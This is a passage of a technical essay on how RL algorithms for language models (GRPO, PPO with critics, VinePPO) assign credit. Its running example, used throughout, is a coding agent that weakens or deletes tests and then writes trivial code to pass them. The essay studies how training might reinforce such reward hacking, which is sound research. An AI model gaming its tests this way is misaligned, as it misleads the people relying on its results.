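Real training runs depart from the proof's conditions in several ways, one of which is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1, this division doesn't change the direction of the average update for a single prompt. Let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the average weights that a success and a failure receive. Neither depends on which tokens the episode contains, so the expected update for that prompt is $(w_1 - w_0)\nabla_\theta J$.

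The factor $w_1 - w_0$ differs between prompts, which is the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues describe, so the total update across prompts no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. With graded scores, even the direction of the update for one prompt can change. Dividing by each episode's own length can also change that direction, with any kind of reward, because the length depends on what the agent did.

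Another departure is that many implementations sample a large batch and then make several updates from it, so the later updates use episodes from an outdated policy. To compensate, they multiply each token's term by an importance ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. Han and Hu show that this corrects for changes in how often the policy chooses each action in a given state, but not for changes in how often each state comes up. If the setup's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 since sampling, still only 10% of the batch's episodes reach the weakened tests, so the exploit gets half the weight it should. The update therefore follows a surrogate objective, which approximates the true objective only while the current policy stays close to the one that generated the samples.

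Multiplying the ratios over the whole episode would remove this bias, but small differences compound. A ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens gives a product of about 22,000, and a few such episodes would dominate the batch. Even fresh samples have some mismatch, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

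Clipping does the most damage to the argument of this section, because it can stop the baseline from cancelling. Suppose the setup's probability has again doubled to 0.2, so its ratio is 2 and the ratio for leaving the tests alone is 0.89. Han and Hu analyse a version of clipping that caps the ratio, say at 1.2, but keeps the token's gradient. A constant $c$ added to every reward should have no effect, and without the cap it has none. With the cap, it changes the expected update to the setup's logit by

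$$c \times (0.1 \times 1.2 \times 0.8 - 0.9 \times 0.89 \times 0.2) = -0.064\,c.$$

Here the multi-turn offset does matter. A filler choice with the same two probabilities, made after the tests are weak, would have $c = 0.6 - 0.24 = 0.36$ and would drift by −0.023 although it has no effect on the reward. With the correct value as its baseline, it would not drift. PPO's usual clipping also upsets the balance, because it removes the gradient in one direction instead of capping the ratio. Han and Hu propose subtracting the average of the ratio-weighted gradient direction over all possible actions, so that constants cancel again.

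### What one group can separate

The proof concerns averages over endless samples, but each update uses a finite group. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, write down what survives. Let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly episode $i$ pushes the parameters in some direction $u$, for example the direction that makes a particular word more likely. Because the group's advantages sum to zero, the total push is

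$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar{m}_u),$$

where $\bar{m}_u$ is the group's average. Up to a factor of $G$, this is the covariance between the advantage and the presence of $u$. Anything equally present in every episode drops out, and anything more common in successes gains.

In a group of eight episodes with two successes and six failures, Dr. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. A closing remark that appears in all eight episodes gets a total of zero, as does a file name that appears in one success and three failures. A setup that appears only in one success gets +0.75, but so does any odd choice that appears only in that episode. Because the setup has a probability of 0.1, about 43% of groups of eight don't contain it, and the total push on its logit in those groups is zero.

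Common tokens benefit most from this kind of filtering. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) discusses equals signs, line breaks and words such as "so", which appear about equally often in right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. It measures how much a group's gradients on a token cancel, using a rate that is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they sum to zero. The rate approaches 1 for these common tokens, whereas the gradients on content words point in similar directions. The rate slightly overstates cancellation for noisy tokens, because eight perpendicular gradients of equal length would already score 0.875.

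Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards* that algorithms must preserve this cancellation. The objective must leave the gradients of a group's tokens exchangeable, so that opposing updates can cancel on frequent tokens that deserve little credit. Otherwise useless updates accumulate and the policy drifts in ways unrelated to the reward. They report that restoring the cancellation made training more stable and improved final performance. The length weights that Fontana and colleagues analysed are a simple case of the problem, since they leave a net update on an opening that every episode shares.

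A group in which every episode gets the same reward does not separate useful tokens from useless ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses a standard GRPO run in which more than half of all tokens belonged to such groups in the middle and late stages of training.

### The cancellation hypothesis

A language model's choices share parameters, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. The argument so far leaves this out, treating each choice as if it had its own adjustable number. To measure the combined effect, Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. They recorded the log-probability of every sampled token immediately before and after a GRPO update.

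Nearly half of the tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, which Cheng and colleagues call token flipping. Successful and failed responses had almost the same proportions of tokens that became more likely, and the changes were of similar size. The shared advantage is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular token's probability will change, even in a single update.

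To explain the flipping, they approximate the effect of one small gradient step on the log-probability of token $j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The sum adds the effects of all the other tokens, which depend on how closely their gradients align with the token's own.

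A second approximation shows which tokens those are. If one considers only the model's last layer, $\langle g_j, g_k \rangle$ becomes the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions multiplied by a factor that depends on its predictions. When both positions hold the same token $o$, this factor is

$$(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o)),$$

where $\pi_j(o)$ is the probability the model gave to $o$ at position $j$. For two occurrences with a probability of 0.1 each, the factor is 0.81, and for two with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0001. For different tokens it is usually close to zero. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model chose with low confidence. The last-layer shortcut is rough: updating only that layer moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as the full update.

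Under the cancellation hypothesis, tokens that appear in both successful and failed responses receive opposing updates that largely cancel, while tokens more specific to successes keep theirs. Training on the group would then credit tokens differently, even though the algorithm gives every token in an episode the same advantage.

Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling by masking a selected set of tokens from the loss, repeating the update, and checking whether a candidate token became less likely than after the normal update. If it did, the masked tokens had been boosting it. Randomly chosen tokens boosted the candidate in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. The figure was about 75% for tokens that matched the candidate and had low confidence, and 66% or 43% for tokens that met only one of those conditions. The test confirms that tokens influence one another in the predicted pattern,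 but not that the pushes from successes and failures cancel. The researchers used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps little more than the sign of each gradient.

Cheng and colleagues addressed the cancellation more directly by comparing two updates made from the same model and the same set of responses, one using all the responses and the other using only the successful ones. The success-only update mainly boosted template and formatting tokens, while the full update shifted the boost towards words that carry the reasoning. Most of the flipping also disappeared without the failed responses.

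The equal-expectation proof suggests a way to interpret this result. With rewards of 0 or 1, removing the failures is much the same as removing the baseline, and the average update for any one prompt keeps its direction. Filler would get no credit on average from success-only training either. Including the failures reduces noise within each batch, so cancellation is better understood as how a finite group approaches the correct average than as a separate source of credit.

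To estimate the value of each token in a sample, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 continuations from just after the token and 256 from just before it, and compared the average rewards. They divided the difference by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, because some continuations from before the token begin with it anyway. For the coding agent's setup, this gives $0.36/0.9 = 0.4$, the advantage over leaving the tests alone.

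Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher average values than tokens it suppressed, in both successful and failed responses. The gap grew with the number of responses per prompt and with batch size. But it was small, on the order of thousandths of a point of reward, while estimating one token's value from 256 continuations can leave a sampling error of 0.04. The result applies to averages over large sets of tokens, so it isn't evidence that any particular token received the right credit.

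The gap also shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all the responses to a prompt failed or nearly all succeeded. Nearly all responses fail when a hack has just appeared on a difficult task, leaving one success and few useful comparisons.

Training frameworks can also weaken the effect, because they often split a batch at random into smaller ones, which separates a prompt's successes from its failures. When Cheng and colleagues kept each prompt's responses together and balanced successes with failures, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 45.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose standard run had collapsed, and from 49.1 to 50.8 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

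Opposing pushes can also hinder learning. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the likelihood of correct responses may barely rise under GRPO, or may even fall. Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that an important function of the group is to prevent false penalties on failed episodes, and they filter out some negative tokens so that training works with one episode per prompt. A setup can receive such penalties because 40% of the episodes that contain it fail.

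### Shared openings and early tokens

Episodes that share an opening can be compared more exactly. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that the GRPO loss is identical to one in which each shared opening has its own reward, equal to the average terminal reward of all the episodes in the group that begin with it. GRPO therefore already gives shared openings their own credit, much as a process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer instead of only its result.

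Like the analysis by Fontana and colleagues, the proof starts from the fact that the episodes' contributions to a shared opening add up, so giving each episode the average of their advantages there has the same effect. The theorem assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally, so the equality would not hold for the original GRPO, which divides by each response's length. The result shows that the uniform credit in the formula differs from the net credit on a shared token, though it adds no information to the update.

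In the coding example, suppose three of eight episodes begin with the same commands that weaken the tests. Two of those three succeed, as does one of the other five. Under Dr. GRPO, each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. The three episodes that share the setup have an average reward of 0.67, compared with a group mean of 0.375, so the setup receives a net credit of +0.29 per episode. In a very large group, the setup's average reward would approach 0.6 and the group mean 0.24, so the credit would approach 0.36, the setup's true advantage.

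Early steps can get more precise credit than later ones. Episodes from one prompt start from the same text and don't rejoin once they diverge, so shared steps are most common near the beginning. A single update can therefore average an early setup's reward over several continuations, while the exploit, which comes after the episodes have diverged, is credited with the reward from only one. But a rare setup seldom benefits in a small group. A setup with a probability of 0.1 appears at least twice in only 19% of groups of eight episodes, compared with 99% of groups of 64.

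An early token can lose probability even when the best episode in the group contains it. Sullivan and Koller give an example with six episodes. Three share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's average reward is 0.33 and the group's is 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening less likely, and this effect is counted three times because three episodes contain the opening.

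They regard this as a flaw that makes good answers harder to exploit, and they propose dividing each token's loss by the number of episodes that share it. The modified method beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five benchmarks. However, the factor of three is correct for the policy gradient, because an opening that the policy produces more often has more influence on its average reward. The group's evidence also supports the negative push, since the opening did worse overall than the alternatives.

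Sullivan and Koller measured how common shared openings are by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had a shared opening, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. A single shared first word counts as an opening, so these figures are weak evidence of how much text the responses shared. The proportion of shared text rose sharply as accuracy levelled off and the responses became more alike.

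Long agent episodes probably share much less opening text. If two episodes have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, 37% of pairs still match after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. Different replies from the environment separate them further. If an agent reads files in its own order and then deletes the difficult tests on its fifth turn, other episodes in the group will rarely have the same text up to that point. The setup is then credited only with the result of its own episode, so separating it from filler depends on many updates or on coupling between similar moves in different contexts. Coupling might still work there because it doesn't require identical openings, but Cheng and colleagues measured it only in single responses to mathematics problems, where correct answers were rewarded.

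## The case that a learned critic credits preparation more precisely

If no other episode in the group shares the setup's text, a critic-free method can credit the setup only according to the final reward of its own episode. A critic's predictions also reflect earlier episodes. Once the critic has learned that deleting tests usually leads to reward, its prediction rises as soon as the agent deletes them, and PPO can credit the deletion whatever happens afterwards. An odd file name doesn't change the prediction, so it gets no credit. On this view PPO is riskier than critic-free methods, because it can single out the setup within one episode. The argument depends on the prediction rising at the deletion, and the critics that researchers have examined on long answers are poor at tracking such changes.

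### From predictions to advantages

PPO's critic reads the text so far and outputs one number, $\hat V(s_t)$, its prediction of the final reward. Training reduces the squared error

$$\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens in a batch. Every token of an episode has the same target, $R$, but the best predictions still differ from token to token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, a different team from the one behind SPPO, show that the error is smallest when each prediction equals the average reward that follows the state. Of the coding episodes that contain a setup, 60% end with a reward of 1, so a well-trained critic predicts 0.6 after the setup and 0.24 at the start. These values change with the policy, so the critic has to keep catching up.

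PPO then computes a one-step surprise at every token, which textbooks call the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

With a terminal reward, $r_t$ is zero before the last token, so the surprise is the change in the critic's prediction. At the last token, the surprise is $R - \hat V(s_T)$, the actual reward minus the final prediction.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from the current token onward, with less weight on the later ones:

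$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

$\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a token gets only its own surprise, while at 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.95 as the usual default for language models, which came from robot simulations and video games. At 0.95, the weight of a surprise halves about every 14 tokens.

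### A critic that predicts the hack

Suppose the critic knows the true values in the coding example. The table lists the surprises along each path.

| Path | At the setup choice | At the exploit choice | At the end | Sum ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, then exploit | +0.36 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.76 |
| Setup, then honest success | +0.36 | −0.40 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| Setup, then honest failure | +0.36 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
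| No setup, honest success | −0.04 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| No setup, honest failure | −0.04 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

At $\lambda = 0$, PPO gives the setup its true advantage of +0.36 in every episode that contains it, even if the agent never uses the exploit and fails. In that case, a shared advantage would give the setup −0.24, while PPO attributes the failure to the later choices. The result is almost the same at $\lambda = 0.95$ if the exploit comes a thousand tokens after the setup, because temporal-difference errors that far away get almost no weight.

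At $\lambda = 1$, the setup's credit is the sum in the last column, the same credit REINFORCE gives it with a baseline of 0.24. The rise in the prediction changes the credit only for later steps, such as the exploit, which gets +0.4 instead of +0.76. So PPO credits the setup more precisely than critic-free training only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and some recent PPO runs on language models set it to 1.

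An accurate critic with a small $\lambda$ leaves the expected change in the setup's log-odds at 0.036 per episode, the same as under REINFORCE, but it makes the estimate less noisy. About 7 episodes give an estimate as precise as REINFORCE gets from 23, so the agent would learn to weaken its tests from about a third as many episodes.

### A critic that does not respond to the setup

Now take a critic that predicts 0.2 everywhere, which was roughly right before the agent began to hack. In a hacked episode, nothing changes its prediction until the reward of 1 arrives, so the only surprise is the final one, $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. If the setup came 1,000 tokens earlier, this surprise reaches it with a weight of

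$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$$

at $\lambda = 0.95$. The setup gets practically no credit from a completely successful hack. At $\lambda = 1$ it gets the full 0.8.

The unit of time matters as much as $\lambda$. If an implementation treats each agent turn as one step, and the setup comes 20 turns before the end, the weight is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ and the credit is 0.29.

A simple formula covers the cases in between. Let $d$ be how much higher the critic's prediction is after the setup than after leaving the tests alone, and let $w$ be the weight with which the final surprise reaches that choice. If the prediction stays flat from there to the end, the average credit for the setup exceeds the average credit for leaving the tests alone by

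$$(1-w)\,d + w \times 0.4.$$

The true difference in expected reward is 0.4. PPO mixes the critic's estimate of this difference with the difference in observed rewards, in proportions set by $w$. Multiplying the result by $0.1 \times 0.9$ gives the expected change in the setup's log-odds.

| Critic's estimate of the difference | 1,000 tokens, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 20 turns, $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
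|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, $d = 0.4$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Blind, $d = 0$ | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Wrong direction, $d = -0.1$ | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

An accurate critic's prediction changes after the setup, but its later temporal-difference errors average to zero, so the first row still holds. In the bottom row, the critic predicts slightly less reward after the setup. With token-level steps and $\lambda = 0.95$, PPO then makes the setup less likely, although the setup triples the agent's chance of reward.

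A critic thus speeds up the learning of a setup only if its prediction rises at or very near the setup's tokens and $\lambda$ is below 1. For the prediction to rise there, the text must contain some sign that the tests are weaker, and the critic must have been trained on enough episodes in which that sign came before a reward. A critic prevents the setup from being learned if its prediction stays flat and $\lambda$ is too small for credit from the reward to reach the setup's tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so even a badly wrong one can add noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average.

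Blocking may be temporary. The exploit comes near the end of the episode, so even a blind critic credits it with most of the final surprise, and the agent can keep improving at it in the 10% of episodes where the tests happen to be weak. If the agent learns to exploit weak tests every time, the setup's true advantage doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. A critic that started to respond then would give the setup much more credit than it could have earned at the beginning.

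### Signal decay and its repair

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance studied plain PPO on problems that need a long chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues found two faults in the critic. The first came from initialising it, as is common practice, from a reward model. That model had been trained to score only finished responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions rose simply because a response was getting longer. GAE counted each rise as a better result than expected, and the earliest tokens received the largest undeserved advantages. To fix this, they pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy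 until it predicted their actual rewards.

The other fault was the decay of the reward signal. Implementations of PPO often use GAE for the critic's targets as well, by adding the estimated advantage to the old prediction. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a blind critic's target for a state 1,000 tokens before the end is almost exactly its old prediction of 0.2. Training therefore barely changes the prediction, and the critic stays blind until corrections have spread back from the end of the response. Yuan and colleagues propose decoupled GAE, which uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller value for the policy's advantages. The critic's targets after a setup are then the actual rewards, which average 0.6.

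With both repairs (VC-PPO), the model solved 41.9% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 5.6% for plain PPO and 35.8% for GRPO, all with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 16,000, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's introduction claims an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares runs with different token limits.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. In responses of several thousand tokens, almost none of the final reward directly reaches the early tokens even at 0.99, so nearly all of their direct credit came from changes in the critic's predictions. The good scores suggest that those changes carried some useful information. Alternatively, the policy may have learned mostly from the late tokens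 and improved on the early ones through shared parameters.

The evidence for decoupling itself is less clear. The run without it also scored 29.4% and matched the $\lambda = 1$ run on three of the four reported measures. If both runs used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, the comparison shows how much noisy policy updates hurt performance but does not test the decay of the critic's targets.

The paper also claims that an arbitrary value function can be used in GAE without biasing the policy gradient. The proof removes only the prediction at the current state, which is a baseline and adds no bias. Predictions for later states remain in the sum and depend on the action, so they can add bias. The blind critic is a counterexample, since at $\lambda = 0.95$ it reduces the setup's average update from 0.036 to practically zero.

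### VAPO's longer reach

An overlapping ByteDance team, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and let the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.05. For a 10,000-token response, this makes $\lambda$ 0.998, so the weight of a surprise halves about every 350 tokens instead of every 14. But the final surprise still reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, and the formula gives much the same weight for any long response. Credit for a setup near the start would still depend entirely on the critic.

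Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without any initial fine-tuning and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. VAPO scored 60.4, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method derived from GRPO. Three repeated VAPO runs all peaked between 60 and 61. Removing one component at a time reduced the score to 11 without value pretraining, 33 without decoupled GAE, 45 without the length-dependent $\lambda$ and 46 without the raised upper clipping limit.

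VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO overstates what the critic contributed. VAPO also has a loss term that raises the probability of every token in a correct response, and without this term it scored 54, four points above DAPO.

That extra term has the same effect as adding REINFORCE, with a baseline of zero and a low weight, to PPO. If the automatic check accepted a hacked episode as correct, the term would reinforce every token in it, including the setup, whatever the critic predicted. A blind critic could then no longer keep all credit from the setup. In the formula above, the term acts like a small extra contribution from the actual rewards that does not shrink with distance.

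### One prediction for the whole prompt

The case for SPPO, which shares one advantage across the whole response, rests on a different diagnosis. Wang and colleagues plotted a token-level critic's predictions for correct and incorrect answers to ten randomly chosen problems. They found that the two sets of predictions overlapped through most of the reasoning and separated only in the last few tokens, and they call this the tail effect. In the coding example, such a critic's predictions would be similar with and without the setup and would change only when the trivial code appeared.

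The SPPO paper objects that a correct response's advantage vanishes near the end, because the critic's prediction has already risen to the reward. This is appropriate, since the remaining tokens change little once the answer is settled and so deserve little credit. The serious problem is that the critic's predictions midway through a response don't distinguish good reasoning from bad. Signal decay cannot explain this, because the paper's PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$.

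SPPO's critic has an easier task, because it only has to predict how often the policy solves a prompt. In a test on 200 prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates. The predictions varied too little, from about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved to about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic had a slightly higher average score than one trained with a full-size critic (58.6 against 58.1), and training used 12.8% less memory.

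SPPO credits a setup much as critic-free training with a learned baseline would. An error in the critic's prediction changes the credit in each episode but not the credit's average effect on the log-odds. Adding this kind of critic therefore neither makes the credit for preparation more precise nor introduces a blind spot.

### Critics that follow the value along a response

The TPPO team tested more directly whether a critic can recognise when an episode improves. At five points in the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they took eight responses to each of 64 mathematics problems. They cut each response at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from every cut to estimate the true value there. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and this estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring cuts.

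An ordinary PPO critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last, no better than a coin toss. When the model wrongly concluded in one response that an equation had a single solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. An audit published with VinePPO was similarly unfavourable to value networks.

Each comparison covers a tenth of a response, so it can miss a sharp rise and fall within that span, and many of the true changes were too small to estimate reliably from 128 samples. Even when Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and looked only at changes larger than the estimated error, a standard critic reached just 51%. If a critic for coding agents were this poor, it would be about as likely to lower its prediction at a setup as to raise it.

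Their proposed critic, TPPO, uses a rule for how a success probability changes when a new token arrives. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

The log-odds of success rise by the logarithm of the ratio between the token's frequency in successes and its frequency in failures. In the coding example, the setup appears in 25% of successful episodes and 5.3% of failures. The logarithm of this ratio is 1.56, which is the increase in log-odds when the probability of success goes from 0.24 to 0.6.

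A standard critic predicts the value at each token separately. TPPO's critic outputs an increment at each token, adds up the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. Its loss compares every one of these probabilities with the final outcome. For an episode of length $T$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the increment at token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - R\big).$$

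If a hack succeeds after the critic predicted failure, the errors at all later tokens combine to raise the setup's increment. But the tokens around the setup receive almost the same correction, so the critic cannot learn from one episode which tokens mattered. Like critic-free training, it needs episodes that contain the setup without those surrounding tokens, or the reverse. The critic may still have an advantage because it can store what it learns and apply it to the next setup immediately.

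With a fixed policy, this design raised the directional accuracy from about 51% to 54% on the clearer changes. The gain over PPO was larger when the policy was training too, at 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points over the last four checks. The models trained with TPPO also did considerably better on seven mathematics benchmarks, in runs with eight responses per prompt:

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
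|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

VAPO finished below GRPO for both models, so its lead in the ByteDance experiments may not carry over to smaller models and other training data. The gap between TPPO and PPO is harder to attribute to better credit assignment, because both used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline and cannot change any token's average credit. The improvement probably came from less noisy updates. TPPO also beat PPO in additional runs with $\lambda = 0.95$ and with $\lambda = 0$ at the level of longer segments. Those runs are closer to the case in which a critic would detect a setup, though Wang and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters and used only binary rewards.

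### Critics against GRPO in late 2026

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, found no overall winner. It covered more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, meaning the number of episodes per update. It used VAPO's formula for $\lambda$ with larger values of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the final surprise reaches the first token of a long episode with a weight of about 0.00005. The weight is 0.14 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.51 when $\alpha$ is 1.5. Under the earlier formula, an early setup would get those fractions of its normal average update if the critic were blind.

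On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 episodes. With batches of 1,024 or more episodes, GRPO tied or led. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line terminal tasks, in episodes of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. On these tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

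Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update's direction matches the true gradient. They approximate the expected cosine between the two, for a batch of $B$ episodes, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch, and $\nu$ measures the noise. A critic usually lowers $\nu$, but relying on its predictions can also lower $c$. In a simulated running task with episodes of 200 actions, GRPO's $\nu$ was about 4,000. By this formula, a batch of 128 would reach 18% of GRPO's maximum cosine, and a batch of 4,000 would reach 71%. Larger batches reduce noise but not a critic's bias. In the extreme case of a blind critic with a short reach, no batch is large enough for the critic to credit the setup.

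Longer episodes favoured PPO in these experiments, which strengthens the concern about agents. But most of the benefit did not require the critic to pass credit backwards. In the simulated control tasks, where scores ranged from 0 to 1, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. The critic helped there mainly as a baseline, which does not single out preparatory steps for credit.

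The computing time each method needs also depends on batch size. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO in 18 to 29% less computing time. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO also has to wait for the slowest episode in each group before it can train.

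Several agent developers have returned to critics. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) chooses PPO over GRPO partly because PPO can assign credit to individual turns, so a faulty tool call can lower one turn's credit without penalising the whole episode. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent with episodes of more than 300 tool calls. Its success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. They sampled one episode per task, which leaves no group to average over, and their reward counted how many of a task's checks passed. Neither paper isolates the critic's effect, because many other parts of the training changed too.

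Developers can also give the critic information that the policy lacks. In the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues, the critic had access to the grading tests and the target state. A critic with this access might detect that an early move would help defeat the tests even when the agent's text gave no sign of it. That would make it more plausible that a critic can credit early steps precisely, and also that it would reinforce the setup for a hack.

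The critic's extra information must not depend on the action under evaluation, or it can bias the update. Grading tests written in advance meet this condition. The final reward does not, but the KAT-Coder report lists final rewards among the critic's possible inputs. A critic that copied the final reward would predict it correctly from the first token. Every surprise would be zero, so neither honest work nor the setup would receive any credit.

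## The case for measuring a step's worth by sampling continuations

A developer who doubts that a critic will notice weakened tests can measure their effect instead. The agent resumes just after the deletion that weakened the tests and finishes the task several times, and its average reward estimates the value of that state. Subtracting the same estimate for the state just before the deletion gives the setup's advantage. No network has to learn beforehand that weak tests lead to reward, and the result doesn't depend on how one episode happened to end. On this view, sampling continuations is the most reliable way to credit a useful step, and also a setup, since the same faulty tests score the continuations.

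### How VinePPO computes an advantage

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) brought this idea to language model training. The name comes from a 2015 variant of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which worked only in environments that could return to an intermediate state. Few simulators allow this, but it is easy with text, because feeding the prompt and the tokens so far back to the model restores the state exactly.

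VinePPO divides each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At each boundary $s_t$ it samples $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from the current policy and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

A step's estimated advantage is the change in this average from one boundary to the next,

$$\hat A_t = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t),$$

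with the actual reward as the final value. Every token of the step gets this number as its weight in PPO's clipped update. The policy does not train on the continuations themselves. In the terms of GAE, this is $\lambda = 0$ with measured values in place of predicted ones. The gradient estimate is unbiased even with a single continuation per boundary, because fresh samples have the right average and the estimate from before the step cannot depend on the step.

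In the coding example, the setup's estimated advantage averages $0.6 - 0.24 = +0.36$, and its variance is $(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.24 \times 0.76)/K$. With $K = 9$, the paper's default, the standard deviation is 0.22, compared with 0.49 for a single observed reward. The estimate is negative about 3% of the time and exactly zero another 5%, whereas REINFORCE gives the setup negative credit in 40% of the episodes that contain it. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed for the standard error of the setup's average update to fall to the size of the update itself.

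| Source of the credit | Standard deviation of the setup's credit | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One observed reward (REINFORCE) | 0.49 | 23 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.65 | 36 |
| $K = 3$ | 0.38 | 17 |
| $K = 9$ | 0.22 | 10 |
| True advantage | 0 | 7 |

With one continuation per boundary, the estimate is noisier than REINFORCE's because it subtracts one random reward from another. With nine continuations per boundary, ten episodes are enough, but measuring the setup takes 18 continuations per episode, so the total is 190 runs of the agent, compared with 23 for REINFORCE. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the same continuations also improve the credit of many other steps, or if generating text takes little compute compared with updating the model.

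The credit a filler step gets depends on where it occurs. An odd file name chosen at the start gets zero credit on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.20, so in a single episode it can still receive as much credit as the setup. Once the trivial code is written and certain to pass, all nine continuations succeed from every later boundary, so a closing remark gets exactly zero. VinePPO leaves such steps out of the loss. Credit is assigned to whole steps, so if the agent names the file and deletes the tests in the same step, both actions get the same credit.

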